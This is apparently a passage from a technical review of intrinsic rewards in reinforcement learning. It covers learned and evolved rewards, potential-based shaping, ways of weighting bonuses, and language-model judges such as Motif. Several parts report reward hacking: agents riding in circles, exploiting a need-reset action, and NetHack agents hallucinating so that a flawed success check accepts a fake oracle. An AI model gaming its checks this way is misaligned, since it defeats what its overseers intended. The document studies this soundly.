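A designer can also pass on knowledge from earlier lifetimes by giving a new agent a trained policy. Zheng and colleagues argue that a policy stores how to act, while a reward stores what to strive for. A reward should therefore remain useful if the agent's body or learning algorithm changes.

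They tested this in a world with objects A, B and C whose values were random but stayed fixed for a lifetime. B was never worth more than zero, so a good agent tries A and C and then keeps choosing the better one. The researchers trained the reward with agents that could move in four directions, then gave it to three kinds of new agent:

- agents whose controls were reversed, so that the action for left moved them right and the action for up moved them down
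- agents that could also move diagonally
- agents that used Q-learning instead of the original policy-gradient algorithm

The reward helped all of them because it depended on how the agent's state changed, not on which action caused the change.

The researchers compared the learned reward with two ways of transferring a policy. MAML learns starting weights for a policy that can adapt to a new task after a few updates. RL² trains a recurrent policy that adapts using its memory of what has happened in the agent's lifetime. Both did badly when the controls were reversed, and neither could be applied to agents with extra actions or a different learning algorithm.

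The disadvantage of storing knowledge in a reward is that the reward affects behaviour only through learning. An agent with the trained reward started with a random policy and had to discover how to move around, whereas MAML and RL² agents did well from the start. With the original controls, RL² performed better than the trained reward, although both reached about the same level in the end. The trained reward did better than MAML.

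These tests changed how the agent acts but not its goals, which favors storing knowledge in a reward. If the goals changed, that knowledge could be wrong. In Empty Rooms, for example, the trained reward stops encouraging exploration after the agent has found one goal, which would be a mistake in a world that also contained a better one. Zheng and colleagues don't claim that rewards are the best place to store knowledge in general, and they suggest combining rewards with other ways of storing it.

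### Other uses of the gradient

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Reward Design via Learning Motivation-Consistent Intrinsic Rewards*, train the intrinsic reward to push the policy in the same direction as the task reward would. Their agent learns only from the intrinsic reward, which is a weighted sum of events that people chose, such as eating food or picking up a weapon. The agent learned faster than the alternatives they tested in grid worlds and on simulated robots. Apart from a term that limits the size of the gradient, their update is nearly the same as LIRPG's, but it measures the effect on the task return at the old policy instead of the new one.

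LIRPG needs the gradient of the agent's policy, so it doesn't work with algorithms that lack one, such as Q-learning. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) derives a similar update that doesn't need this gradient, so it can train a reward for any reinforcement learning agent.

*Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments* (2026) uses gradients of this kind to improve a policy instead of a reward. It trains an exploratory policy on each of several intrinsic rewards. When these policies find task reward, the method passes the gradient of the task return back through them to a base policy. The base policy can then learn from rewards it would rarely find by itself.

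### Evolving the mix of rewards during training

An agent may need different rewards at different stages of learning. Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba (2026), in *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used evolution to decide how the mix should change. The agent's reward is

$$r = r_{\text{task}} + 0.003\left[\alpha(t)\, r_{\text{agency}} + \beta(t)\, r_{\text{novelty}} + \gamma(t)\, r_{\text{reactivity}}\right],$$

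where $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are weights that vary over training. Agency pays 1 whenever the agent's position, direction or cargo changes. Novelty is the count-based bonus $1/\sqrt{N}$. Reactivity pays more the closer the agent is to the goal, so it relies on the designer knowing where the goal is and is not an intrinsic reward in the usual sense.

A schedule sets each weight at five evenly spaced points in training and changes it steadily between them, so each schedule is a list of 15 numbers. Four evolutionary algorithms searched for good schedules over 15 generations, testing each candidate by training a new agent with PPO. The tasks came from MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds. In DoorKey, the agent has to unlock a door to reach a goal, and in KeyCorridor it has to find a key and fetch a ball from a locked room. The table shows the average task return over ten training runs.

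| Reward | DoorKey | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| task reward only | 0.668 | 0.871 |
| schedule evolved by L-SHADE | 0.744 | 0.266 |
| schedule evolved by DE | 0.730 | 0.266 |
| schedule evolved by CMA-ES | 0.714 | 0.902 |
| schedule evolved by xNES | 0.672 | 0.755 |
| agency, then novelty, then reactivity | 0 | 0 |
| reactivity, then novelty, then agency | 0 | 0.628 |
| equal weights throughout | 0 | 0 |

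The schedule that runs from agency through novelty to reactivity imitates the order in which psychologists say these motives appear in children. It failed on both tasks, and all the evolved schedules began with novelty instead.

The gains over the task reward are small compared with the variation between runs, and Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba didn't test whether they were statistically significant. Evolution contributed little on KeyCorridor, where the first, random generation already contained the best schedule. CMA-ES and xNES found the same mix of rewards there but scored 0.902 and 0.755, so the gap must come from the overall size of the weights or from chance. The search tested each schedule in only one training run, which may explain why two of the KeyCorridor schedules later scored zero in seven of their ten runs.

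### Compute and unfamiliar conditions

Search methods need a complete training run to test each candidate. *Beyond Scripted Search* (2026) points out that learning a better way to propose candidates would take even more training, because it would require many separate searches to learn from. Meta-gradient methods improve the reward during training but still need a lot of experience. According to the settings that Zheng and colleagues list, training the reward for Empty Rooms took about 500 million steps, or about 25,000 times the length of the longest possible lifetime in that environment.

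Search has the advantage of evaluating a reward by its effect on the whole training run, whereas a meta-gradient covers only one policy update in LIRPG and five in the lifetime method. Covering more updates takes more memory and computation, and may bring back the unstable gradients that Dabney and Barto found.

Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, tested whether a reward found by search still works when conditions change. The candidates gave an agent four needs, which it could relieve by seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping something, or operating a door or box. If $h_k$ is the level of need $k$ and $w_k$ is its weight, the reward for a step is the decrease in

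$$V(h) = \sum_k w_k h_k^2.$$

Each need starts at 0.5 in every episode. With a weight of 1, relieving one completely earns 0.25, and relieving it again earns nothing unless the need has grown back. The search chose a weight, an amount of relief and a rate of regrowth for each need, for a total of 12 numbers. It used 1,560 training runs of about 2 million steps each, or about 3.1 billion steps in all.

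Half of the search runs went to CMA-ES and half to randomly drawn candidates. When Metoyer retested the three best candidates from each method, those from CMA-ES all scored lower than before, while the random ones scored higher. The first scores came from only three runs per task, so the highest were partly due to luck. On the two training tasks, he found no clear difference between the two methods' final choices.

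The reward chosen from CMA-ES transferred to a new MiniGrid task, where it did better than the random-search reward, an episodic novelty bonus or the task reward alone. But only 4 of 20 agents solved the task with it, whereas all 20 did with a hand-designed reward that used knowledge of the task to detect keys and locked doors.

Metoyer also trained new agents on one of the original tasks after adding an action that set all their needs to zero. Taking this action on the first step of an episode earned an intrinsic reward of 0.64, as much as the agent could earn in the whole episode by any other means. Average success over training fell from 83% to 14%, lower than with the task reward alone. No such action had existed during the search, so the search had not penalized rewards that an agent could exploit in this way.

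## Combining intrinsic reward with the task reward

An agent that receives both kinds of reward usually learns from a weighted sum,

$$r_t = r^{\text{task}}_t + \beta\, r^{\text{int}}_t,$$

where the designer chooses the weight $\beta$. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can use this sum. But the sum changes the problem that the agent is solving, and the best policy for the new problem may be a poor one for the task.

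Suppose an agent is standing beside an exit that ends the episode and gives a task reward of 1. If the agent stays in the room, it gets a bonus of 0.02 per step, after weighting, and the bonus never runs out. With a discount factor of 0.99, staying forever is worth

$$0.02 + 0.99 \times 0.02 + 0.99^2 \times 0.02 + \dots = \frac{0.02}{1 - 0.99} = 2.$$

Staying for $k$ steps and then leaving is worth $2 - 0.99^k$, which rises with $k$, so the agent never takes the exit. More training doesn't help, because staying is the best policy for the combined reward. A bonus of less than 0.01 per step would be harmless here, but to work that out the designer would have to know how large the task reward is and how long the agent could keep collecting the bonus.

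Bonuses that shrink with repeated visits make an agent delay collecting the task reward rather than refuse it permanently. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, work this out for a bonus of $\alpha/n$, where $n$ counts the visits to a square within the episode. If the agent is about to collect a task reward of 1, waiting one more step reduces the discounted value of that reward by $1-\gamma$ and earns a bonus of $\alpha/(n+1)$. With $\alpha = 0.025$ and $\gamma = 0.995$, the reduction is 0.005, so the agent gains by waiting until it has been on the square four times.

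### Shaping rewards that cancel out

Designers had the same trouble with rewards they added by hand. Forbes and colleagues mention an agent that earned reward for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal and learned to ride in small circles. A soccer robot that earned reward for touching the ball learned to stand next to it and vibrate. Both agents could collect the added reward repeatedly because they lost no reward for undoing their progress.

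In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a form of added reward that rules this out. The designer picks any function $\Phi$ of the state, called the potential, and adds

$$F(s, s') = \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

whenever the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$. Their theorem states that the best policies with this reward are exactly the best policies without it.

The proof consists of adding up the shaping rewards along a path:

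$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t \big[\gamma \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \big[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big] + \big[\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)\big] + \dots = \gamma^N \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0).$$

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. If the task goes on forever and $\Phi$ is bounded, $\gamma^N \Phi(s_N)$ shrinks to zero and only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The agent can't change its starting state, so the shaping reward shifts the return of every policy by the same amount and preserves their ranking. The same holds from any later state, so the value of every action in state $s$ falls by $\Phi(s)$, which doesn't change which action is best.

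In episodic tasks, the agent's actions may affect where an episode ends, and therefore the value of $\gamma^N \Phi(s_N)$. Marek Grześ showed in 2017 that setting the potential to zero at the end of each episode restores the guarantee.

In the exit example, a shaping reward can still give the agent 0.02 for each step in the room. This requires the room to have a potential of −2, because $0.99 \times (-2) - (-2) = 0.02$. The potential after the exit is 0, so leaving gives a shaping reward of $0 - (-2) = 2$ in addition to the task reward of 1. Leaving immediately is now worth 3 and staying forever is still worth 2, so the agent leaves. If the designer forgot Grześ's correction and also gave the exit a potential of −2, leaving would be worth only $1 + 0.02 = 1.02$, and the agent would stay.

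Ng and colleagues suggested using the best policy's value function as the potential. The best action in every state then has a shaped value of zero and every worse action has a negative one, so the agent doesn't need to look ahead. A designer who knew this function would already have solved the task, but a rough estimate can still speed up learning.

### Why most bonuses lack this form

Novelty and curiosity bonuses usually reward the agent for reaching something unfamiliar but do not penalize it for going back. NovelD, for example, rewards the increase in novelty from one state to the next, which resembles a change in potential, but it replaces every decrease with zero. Malegaonkar and colleagues point out that neither NovelD nor E3B is potential-based, so either may change which policy is best.

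Most bonuses also depend on the agent's history as well as its current state, and they change as the agent learns. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that the classical guarantee covers only potentials that stay fixed during training, but Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko extended it in 2012 to potentials that vary over time. The main obstacle is that no later deduction cancels the bonus.

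### Making the agent pay the bonus back

Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, introduced a method called PBIM (potential-based intrinsic motivation) that adds the missing repayment. The agent receives its bonuses $F_0, F_1, \dots$ as usual until the last step of the episode, when it receives

$$F'_{N-1} = -\sum_{n=0}^{N-2} \gamma^{\,n-(N-1)} F_n.$$

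Dividing by powers of $\gamma$ makes the final deduction larger for earlier bonuses. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a bonus of 0.02 received 100 steps before the end leads to a deduction of about 0.055 on the last step, which cancels the bonus exactly after discounting. The discounted bonuses and deductions therefore sum to zero over the episode, whatever the agent does.

The guarantee requires that each bonus depend only on what the agent has done so far. This is true of most novelty and curiosity bonuses but not of most empowerment rewards, which depend partly on later actions.

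An agent that knew that later deductions cancel the bonuses would ignore them. The bonuses have an effect only because the agent receives each one immediately and takes much longer to learn about the deduction. Forbes and colleagues consider this delay an advantage because it gives the agent time to explore before it learns that the bonuses add nothing overall.

A fixed penalty at the end of an episode can also mislead the agent temporarily. If bonuses are always positive, the last step always brings a large loss, and the agent may learn to avoid the goal because reaching it ends the episode. A normalised version first subtracts the average bonus from each bonus, so that both the bonuses and the final penalty average zero.

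Forbes and colleagues then generalised PBIM to generalized reward matching (GRM), in which the designer decides when the agent repays each bonus. In the versions they tested, repayment comes after a delay of $D$ steps, or at the end of the episode if that is sooner:

$$F'_t = F_t - \gamma^{-D} F_{t-D}.$$

When the delay $D$ is 0, the bonus disappears, and when it is very long, GRM becomes PBIM. GRM provably covers exactly the potential-based rewards that preserve the best policies.

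#### Results in small grids

The main test used DoorKey with the $\alpha/n$ bonus. A well-trained agent reaches the goal in about 36 steps on average, and an episode ends after 640 steps if the agent hasn't reached it. The weak-bonus setting used $\alpha = 0.005$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, and the strong-bonus setting used $\alpha = 0.025$ and $\gamma = 0.995$.

| Added reward | Weak bonus: steps per episode | Strong bonus: steps per episode | Strong bonus: training steps needed |
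|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.9 | 634.8 | never learned |
| plain bonus | 37.3 | 62.0 | 6.07 million |
| PBIM | 37.1 | 634.7 | never learned |
| PBIM, normalised | 36.4 | 51.2 | 1.26 million |
| GRM, delay 1 | 36.2 | 35.7 | 5.86 million |
| GRM, delay 1, normalised | 36.9 | 37.5 | 1.67 million |
| GRM, delay 10 | 37.4 | 37.6 | 1.18 million |
| GRM, delay 10, normalised | 36.8 | 38.0 | 1.19 million |

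The strong bonus makes waiting worthwhile, and agents with the plain bonus took 62 steps to do what other agents did in 36 to 38. When the bonus was weak, waiting was never worthwhile by the rule above, and the plain bonus did little harm. GRM with a delay of 10 steps kept nearly all of the bonus's benefit for exploration and stopped the agents from waiting.

The theorem guarantees the same best policies for every converted bonus in the table, but one bonus failed completely under the strong setting and others differed fivefold in training time. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because the figures appear to come from one training run per setting, and the agent without a bonus learned the task at one discount factor but failed at a slightly higher one.

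In a second test, an agent had to walk along the edge of a cliff, and the shortest safe route took 13 steps. This task is easy enough that a bonus can only hinder learning. Q-learning without a bonus found the best route in about 500 episodes. With an RND bonus, the agent took about 4,000 episodes to earn similar rewards and settled on a longer route. The normalised versions of PBIM and GRM learned about as fast as the agent without a bonus. The researchers had slowed down RND's predictor so that the bonus would not fade on its own, which made it more distracting than it might normally be.

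### Conversion fails on *Montezuma's Revenge*

The grids were small enough for an agent to find the best policy. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested the same methods on *Montezuma's Revenge*, using RND as the bonus.

PBIM never scored a point. An episode can last 4,500 steps, and with a discount factor of 0.99, a bonus from the start of such an episode is multiplied by about $10^{19}$ when PBIM subtracts it at the end. The first such penalty overwhelmed everything else the agent had learned, and the agent settled on standing still. GRM did best when it subtracted each bonus one step later, which keeps the multiplier close to 1, but it still scored significantly less than plain RND.

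The researchers then developed ADOPS (action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping), which changes a bonus only when it would alter the agent's preferences. The agent keeps separate estimates of future task reward and future bonuses. For each action, ADOPS applies one of two rules:

- If the action is worse for the task than the agent's current policy, ADOPS lowers the bonus just enough that the action also looks worse overall.
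- If the action is at least as good for the task as the current policy, ADOPS raises the bonus, if necessary, until the action looks at least as good overall.

In the exit example, the agent currently leaves at once, which is worth 1. Waiting one step first would be worth 0.99 in task reward plus a bonus of 0.02, for a total of 1.01, so the agent would start to wait. ADOPS cuts this bonus to just under 0.01, so leaving at once is still worth more. When two routes are equally good for the task, ADOPS still lets the agent earn more bonus on one than on the other during training, which potential-based methods don't allow.

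ADOPS is consistent with Ng and colleagues' result that only potential-based shaping is safe in every environment, because it uses value estimates for the particular environment the agent is in. Its guarantee therefore depends on how accurate those estimates are. The proof also assumes that the learning algorithm won't settle on a policy if changing one action would never hurt and would sometimes help.

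The estimates are poor early in training, so a variant called ADOPES phases the corrections in gradually. Over 20 runs of each method, all versions of ADOPS did better on average than plain RND, but only ADOPES's improvement was statistically significant ($p = 0.038$). This evidence is weak because the researchers tested several versions. Halving the bonus's weight made ADOPES learn faster, which suggests that the usual weight for RND is too high and that tuning the weight alone might achieve some of the same gain.

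### Whether an unchanged optimum is worth having

Singh and colleagues had argued against this line of work before it began. They cite Eric Wiewiora's 2003 result that adding a potential-based reward has the same effect as starting the agent's $Q$ values at the potential instead of at zero. Further learning overwrites the starting values, so the help is temporary. They also point out that preserving the best policy is of little use to an agent that can't reach it. Such an agent needs a reward that changes its behaviour permanently, which potential-based shaping can't provide.

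In their foraging experiment, for example, the forager plans as well as its faulty model allows. Adding a potential that depends on what it observes would not change any of its plans, so it would still keep returning to the same empty corner.

The cliff-walking agent is the opposite case. It has thousands of episodes to learn a 13-step route and will find that route if nothing interferes. A bonus that changes the best policy can only make this agent worse, so the guarantee preserves a policy that the agent will reach.

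*Montezuma's Revenge* is closer to the foraging case. No agent in these experiments came near the best possible score, and plain RND, which does not guarantee an unchanged optimum, beat the methods before ADOPS that do. A designer should therefore insist on an unchanged optimum when the agent has the time and ability to approach it, and otherwise judge the reward by the score the agent reaches in the time it has.

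However, Singh and colleagues' argument is too strong for agents limited to planning $H$ steps ahead. The shaping rewards along such an agent's plan add up to $\gamma^H \Phi(s_H) - \Phi(s_0)$. The first term doesn't vanish, so the agent can use it to judge how promising the plan's final state is. A good potential can therefore make up for shallow planning throughout the agent's lifetime, without changing which policy is best.

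An agent can also fail to learn the optimal policy even when the added reward leaves that policy unchanged. Malegaonkar and colleagues gave agents a reward for re-entering squares they already knew, and made it small enough to pass the test in the exit example. Each reward was $0.1/128$, so with a discount factor of 0.995, collecting one at every step forever would be worth only 0.16, compared with 1 for reaching the goal. Reaching the goal was still the best policy, but without an exploration bonus, even the networks with memory rarely learned to do it.

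### Practical ways to balance the two rewards

Most designers don't convert the bonus. They control its influence in other ways, which come with weaker guarantees or none.

#### Fading the bonus

The simplest method is to lower the weight on the intrinsic reward during training. In the exit example, the agent starts to leave once the weight falls below half its original value. In 2022, Parisa Behboudian and colleagues made this systematic with PIES, which lowers the weight linearly to zero. The agent finishes training on the task reward alone, so the best policies at the end are the same as those for the original task.

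On *Montezuma's Revenge*, Forbes and colleagues scheduled the bonus to reach zero halfway through training. The agent did well at first, but its score dropped sharply as the halfway point approached and never recovered. The early success is probably another sign that RND's usual weight is too high. The drop shows the risk of a fixed schedule, which removes the bonus even if the agent still needs it. Some bonuses, such as information gain, fade on their own as the agent learns, but Caron and colleagues warn that a bonus that persists may bias the final policy.

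#### Separate value estimates

Burda and colleagues' RND agent learns separate value functions for the task reward and the bonus, and adds them together when updating its policy. This lets the designer treat the two rewards differently. For example, the agent can discount bonuses more steeply, or count bonuses earned after the end of a game while the task return stops there.

Separate estimates don't remove the conflict. If the agent in the exit example discounted its bonuses by 0.9 instead of 0.99, staying forever would be worth only 0.2. But waiting one step and then leaving would still be worth $0.02 + 0.99 = 1.01$, slightly more than leaving now, and the same would be true on the next step.

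#### Separate policies

An agent can also learn several policies at once, each with its own weight for the bonus, as Never Give Up and Agent57 do. If a policy's weight is zero, the bonus can't change which behavior is optimal for it.

In the exit example, a curious policy might wander the room forever, but if it ever happened to go through the exit, the policy with zero weight on the intrinsic reward could learn to go straight there. This requires a learning algorithm that can use experience from other policies, and much of that experience may be irrelevant to the task.

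#### Constrained optimisation

In 2022 Eric Chen and colleagues introduced EIPO (extrinsic-intrinsic policy optimization), which adjusts the weight by checking whether the bonus is costing the agent task reward. It trains a second policy on the task reward alone and requires the main policy to do at least as well on the task:

$$\max_\pi \; J^{\text{task}}(\pi) + J^{\text{int}}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J^{\text{task}}(\pi) \ge J^{\text{task}}(\pi_{\text{task}}),$$

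where $J$ is the expected return from each kind of reward. A standard way to solve such a problem is to introduce a multiplier $\lambda$ and maximise $(1+\lambda)\,J^{\text{task}} + J^{\text{int}}$, raising $\lambda$ whenever the main policy falls short.

Suppose the task-only policy has learned to take the exit while the main policy stays in the room. The main policy earns no task reward, so $\lambda$ rises. Once $\lambda$ passes 1, leaving is worth more than 2 and the main policy leaves too. If neither policy has found the exit, the main policy earns as much task reward as the task-only policy and can keep exploring. Forbes and colleagues object that EIPO doesn't guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same, and that it needs extra networks and computation.

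#### Weights that depend on the state

At any given time, all these methods use the same weight in every state, though curiosity may be useful in only some of them. In *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) use a small network to choose a weight $\beta(s)$ for each state. Their method, ACWI, trains this network to increase the correlation between the weighted bonus, $\beta(s_t)\, r^{\text{int}}_t$, and the discounted task reward that follows. States where a large bonus tends to come before success get a higher weight. Another term keeps the weights near 1, and the method limits them to between 0.1 and 2.

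Nguyen and Nguyen tested ACWI with Pathak's curiosity reward on five MiniGrid tasks, with five runs each. On four of them, it learned as well as or better than agents with fixed weights, and varied less between runs. In two tasks where the researchers tracked the weights, most fell to the minimum once the agent had learned the task.

The fifth task was a large empty room with a reward only at the goal. ACWI brought no clear gain there, because nearly every return was zero and the bonus had nothing to correlate with. LIRPG has the same weakness, since it too learns from task reward the agent has already found. Correlation could in principle also mislead the network, because a bonus may be large just before success without having helped cause it.

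### How bonuses fare across tasks

Researchers have tuned and tested many of these bonuses on *Montezuma's Revenge*, so it is unclear whether they help elsewhere. Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) compared pseudo-counts, RND and Pathak's curiosity reward in *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*. Every agent used Rainbow, a strong version of deep Q-learning, and trained for 200 million frames. The researchers tuned the bonuses on *Montezuma's Revenge* and kept the same settings for the other games.

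The bonuses clearly helped on *Montezuma's Revenge*, where agents with a bonus consistently reached 2,500 points and ε-greedy exploration did poorly. Bellemare's pseudo-count, the oldest method, reached about 5,000 points and matched the newer ones.

On five of six other games that researchers consider hard to explore, however, the bonuses did no better than ε-greedy, and on *Gravitar* ε-greedy beat them by a wide margin. In a set of mostly easy games, pseudo-counts did worse than ε-greedy on every game except *Seaquest*, while RND and the curiosity reward only matched it. Taïga and colleagues suggest that earlier progress on the hard games came largely from better learning algorithms. In a later version covering the whole Atari set, *On Bonus Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (2020), they likewise attributed recent gains on *Montezuma's Revenge* more to changes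 in architecture than to better exploration.

These tests put RND at a disadvantage in two ways. The 2019 version used only RND's bonus, without other parts of the method that Burda and colleagues had found critical, such as the separate value estimates. It was also trained for only 200 million frames, about a tenth of the experience in Burda's main experiments. Agent57 later showed that an agent with novelty bonuses can do well on all 57 games, at least with an enormous amount of experience and a way to choose the bonus's weight for each game. But Agent57 differs from Rainbow in many other ways, so its success doesn't show how much the bonus contributed.

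No newer study seems to compare bonuses on the full Atari set with a single fixed agent. The most careful recent comparison is Malegaonkar and colleagues' 2026 study, which covers only three small environments but repeats each combination of bonus, network and reward ten times. It supports Taïga's conclusion that success on one task is a poor guide to success on others, since the same bonus could help or hurt on the invisible path depending on what the task rewarded.

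Malegaonkar and colleagues also tried raising the weight of the bonus tenfold, which increased RetNet's success from 0.300 to 0.475 but reduced that of the older GRU network from 0.175 to 0.133. The right weight therefore depends on the agent as well as the task, so a weight tuned for one network may be wrong for another.

Other recent results agree, though each is narrow. *Mixture of Autoencoder Experts Guidance using Unlabeled and Incomplete Data for Exploration* (2025) reports that RND, Pathak's curiosity reward and a third bonus can all slow learning when the task reward is already frequent. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025), an agent given a bonus for learning progress earned points on *Montezuma's Revenge* within 20 million steps. RND needed 50 million, and the researchers' own version of Never Give Up earned none in that time. One would expect the reverse from the published scores, probably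 because those came from far longer training.

*Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests its method on six Atari games, chosen to include both hard and easy ones. The method adds a bonus to an action's estimated value instead of to the reward, and it beat bootstrapped Q-learning, an established alternative, on all six. This is an encouraging sign that a bonus can help on hard games without hurting on easy ones, but six games with three runs of each agent are too few to overturn Taïga's result.

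## Intrinsic rewards and language models

A novelty bonus rewards an agent equally for finding a new key and a new patch of wall, although a person would guess that the key matters more. Language models can often predict this too, because they are trained on text that people wrote. Researchers therefore use them to evaluate other agents and supply intrinsic rewards. Researchers also use intrinsic rewards to train language models themselves, mostly to solve mathematical problems.

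### Motif: rewards from a language model's choices

NetHack is a video game in which the player explores a dungeon, collects items and fights monsters. On 10% to 20% of its screens, a short message describes what has just happened, such as "The door opens." Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, turned a language model's judgements of these messages into a reward. Their method has three steps:

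1. Show a language model pairs of messages from recorded games and ask which is better. It may decline to choose.
2. Fit a small network that gives each message a number, with higher numbers for the messages that the language model chose.
3. Train an agent on these numbers, alone or together with the task reward.

The recorded games came from agents at various stages of training to maximise the game score. The language model was the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. Before each choice, it had to summarise its knowledge of NetHack and analyse the two messages.

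In the second step, the network assigns a reward $r_\phi$ to each message, and these rewards imply a probability that the language model will choose message 1 over message 2:

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{r_\phi(1)}}{e^{r_\phi(1)} + e^{r_\phi(2)}}.$$

If the two rewards are 1 and −1, the probability of choosing the option with the higher reward is 0.88. Training adjusts the rewards until the probabilities fit the language model's recorded choices. For pairs where the language model declined to choose, training moves the two rewards closer together.

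The agent then receives

$$r_{\text{int}}(m) = \frac{r_\phi(m)}{N(m)^{\beta}} \quad \text{if } r_\phi(m) \ge \epsilon, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise},$$

where $N(m)$ counts how often message $m$ has appeared in the current episode. With $\beta = 1$, the fourth appearance earns a quarter of the full reward. The threshold $\epsilon$ removes low rewards, which are mostly noise from an imperfect judge. The agent does not consult the language model while it trains, because the small network has taken its place.

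#### Results in NetHack

An agent trained only on Motif's reward got a higher game score than one trained on the score itself, and an agent trained on both did better still. Klissarov and colleagues believe that no deep reinforcement learning agent trained only on an intrinsic reward had previously outperformed one trained on the task reward in a complex game where the task reward is fairly frequent.

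The agent received some information about the score indirectly. The prompt mentioned maximising the score, killing monsters, collecting gold and going down the dungeon, and the recorded games came from agents that had trained on the score. The hints in the prompt helped, but a prompt without any information about the game also worked well.

The agent trained on the score alone hurried down the dungeon, where new levels and gold earn points, and met monsters it was too weak to fight. The agent trained on Motif's reward alone killed more monsters, gained more experience and lived longer. The agent trained on both rewards used similar fighting skills to go deeper, but died sooner than Motif's agent.

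Many of the messages with the highest rewards concern exploration, such as the one about the door. Motif rewards the agent for opening a door, while a novelty bonus rewards it for what it finds behind the door. The best reward in the Boxes experiment likewise favoured opening boxes before there was any food, but finding that reward took a long search, whereas Motif takes its reward from what people have written about games.

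The advantage was clearest when the task reward was sparse. Two tasks rewarded agents only for reaching the third or fourth level of the dungeon. Agents with the task reward alone never succeeded, nor did agents with an added RND bonus. Motif's agents made significant progress, even without the task reward. On the easier task of reaching the second level, Motif learned faster than RND but ended with a lower success rate.

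#### An agent that hallucinated its goal

The hardest task rewards the agent for finding the oracle, a character who lives more than five levels down. No earlier method had made meaningful progress on it without human demonstrations. Agents trained with both Motif's reward and the task reward succeeded about 30% of the time, but they almost never left the first level.

The agents had learned to survive for thousands of turns until they met a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen. They killed it and ate its corpse. While an agent hallucinates, monsters look like other characters. The agents then stayed near a monster without attacking it until it happened to look like the oracle and the program that checks for success accepted it as the oracle.

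Klissarov and colleagues call this misalignment by composition, because the rewards led to acceptable behaviour separately but not together. Agents trained on the task reward alone never found the trick, but they never found the oracle either, so this is weak evidence that the task reward was sound. The flaw was in the check for success, and agents learned from Motif's reward to survive long enough to exploit it.

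When the researchers reworded the prompt without changing its meaning much, agents went down the dungeon to look for the real oracle. The same rewording made no significant difference when the task was to maximise the score. A prompt tested on one task may therefore produce unexpected behaviour on another. Motif also made progress when the researchers corrected the check to ignore hallucinations, but it succeeded less often.

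### A judge that rates novelty

In Motif, the language model judges only whether an event is good, and a separate count discourages repetition. *Can Jev Be Your Q or Policy in Reinforcement Learning?* (Ma, Yang et al., 2026) instead uses a model to rate novelty directly. The model, Jev, returns probabilities for a fixed list of answers rather than writing text. It receives a description of the agent's situation and history, including visit counts, and rates the novelty as zero, low, medium, high or very high, with values of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The bonus is the average of these values weighted by Jev's probabilities, so a 60% chance of "high" and a 40% chance of "medium" give $0.6 \times 0.75 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.65$.

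Ma and colleagues tested three versions of the bonus, based on a rating of the agent's action, the whole transition, or the state the agent reached. They added each version to the task reward of a deep Q-learning agent in nine MiniGrid tasks and three Atari games. Each improved performance on some tasks, but none was best on all of them.

The researchers ran two follow-up experiments to find out where the improvements came from. First, they trained new agents on the recorded experience of earlier ones, using only the task reward. In LavaGap, a task where the agent must cross a strip of lava through a gap, agents learned more from experience produced with the state bonus than from ordinary experience. Both sets of experience covered the same number of places on average, so wider coverage does not explain the difference. Second, they replaced each rating with the average rating for states that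 agents had visited about as often at that stage of training. The original ratings worked better on two of three tasks, which suggests that Jev's judgements contributed something beyond the visit counts it received.

The evidence is still limited. Each result comes from three training runs of at most 50,000 decisions, and Jev's descriptions may have contained information that the agent lacked.

### What counts as novelty in text

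*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines the terms of reinforcement learning for the case where the learner is a language model. The state is the prompt plus the text the model has written so far. An action is the next token, which is a word or part of one, and an episode is a complete answer. The task reward usually comes only at the end, for example 1 if the final answer to a maths problem is correct and 0 otherwise.

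Most of the methods below build on an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). For each problem, the model writes a group of $G$ answers with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and each answer gets a score, called its advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}.$$

Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative ones less likely. If one answer in six is correct, it gets an advantage of 2.24 and each of the others gets −0.45. If all six are correct or all six are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. When all are wrong, the model is much like an agent that has never opened the combination lock. Training on correctness tends to make answers less varied over time, which leaves the model with fewer alternatives to learn from.

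An exploration bonus could help, but visit counts are useless for language models because almost every partial answer is a new state. Researchers have instead measured variety in tokens, whole answers and reasoning paths.

For tokens, the usual measure is the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities. An entropy bonus keeps the model's choices varied, but it depends only on the probabilities, not on which token the model picks. From the same probabilities, a likely token that turns out to be wrong therefore earns the same bonus as an unlikely token that turns out to be right.

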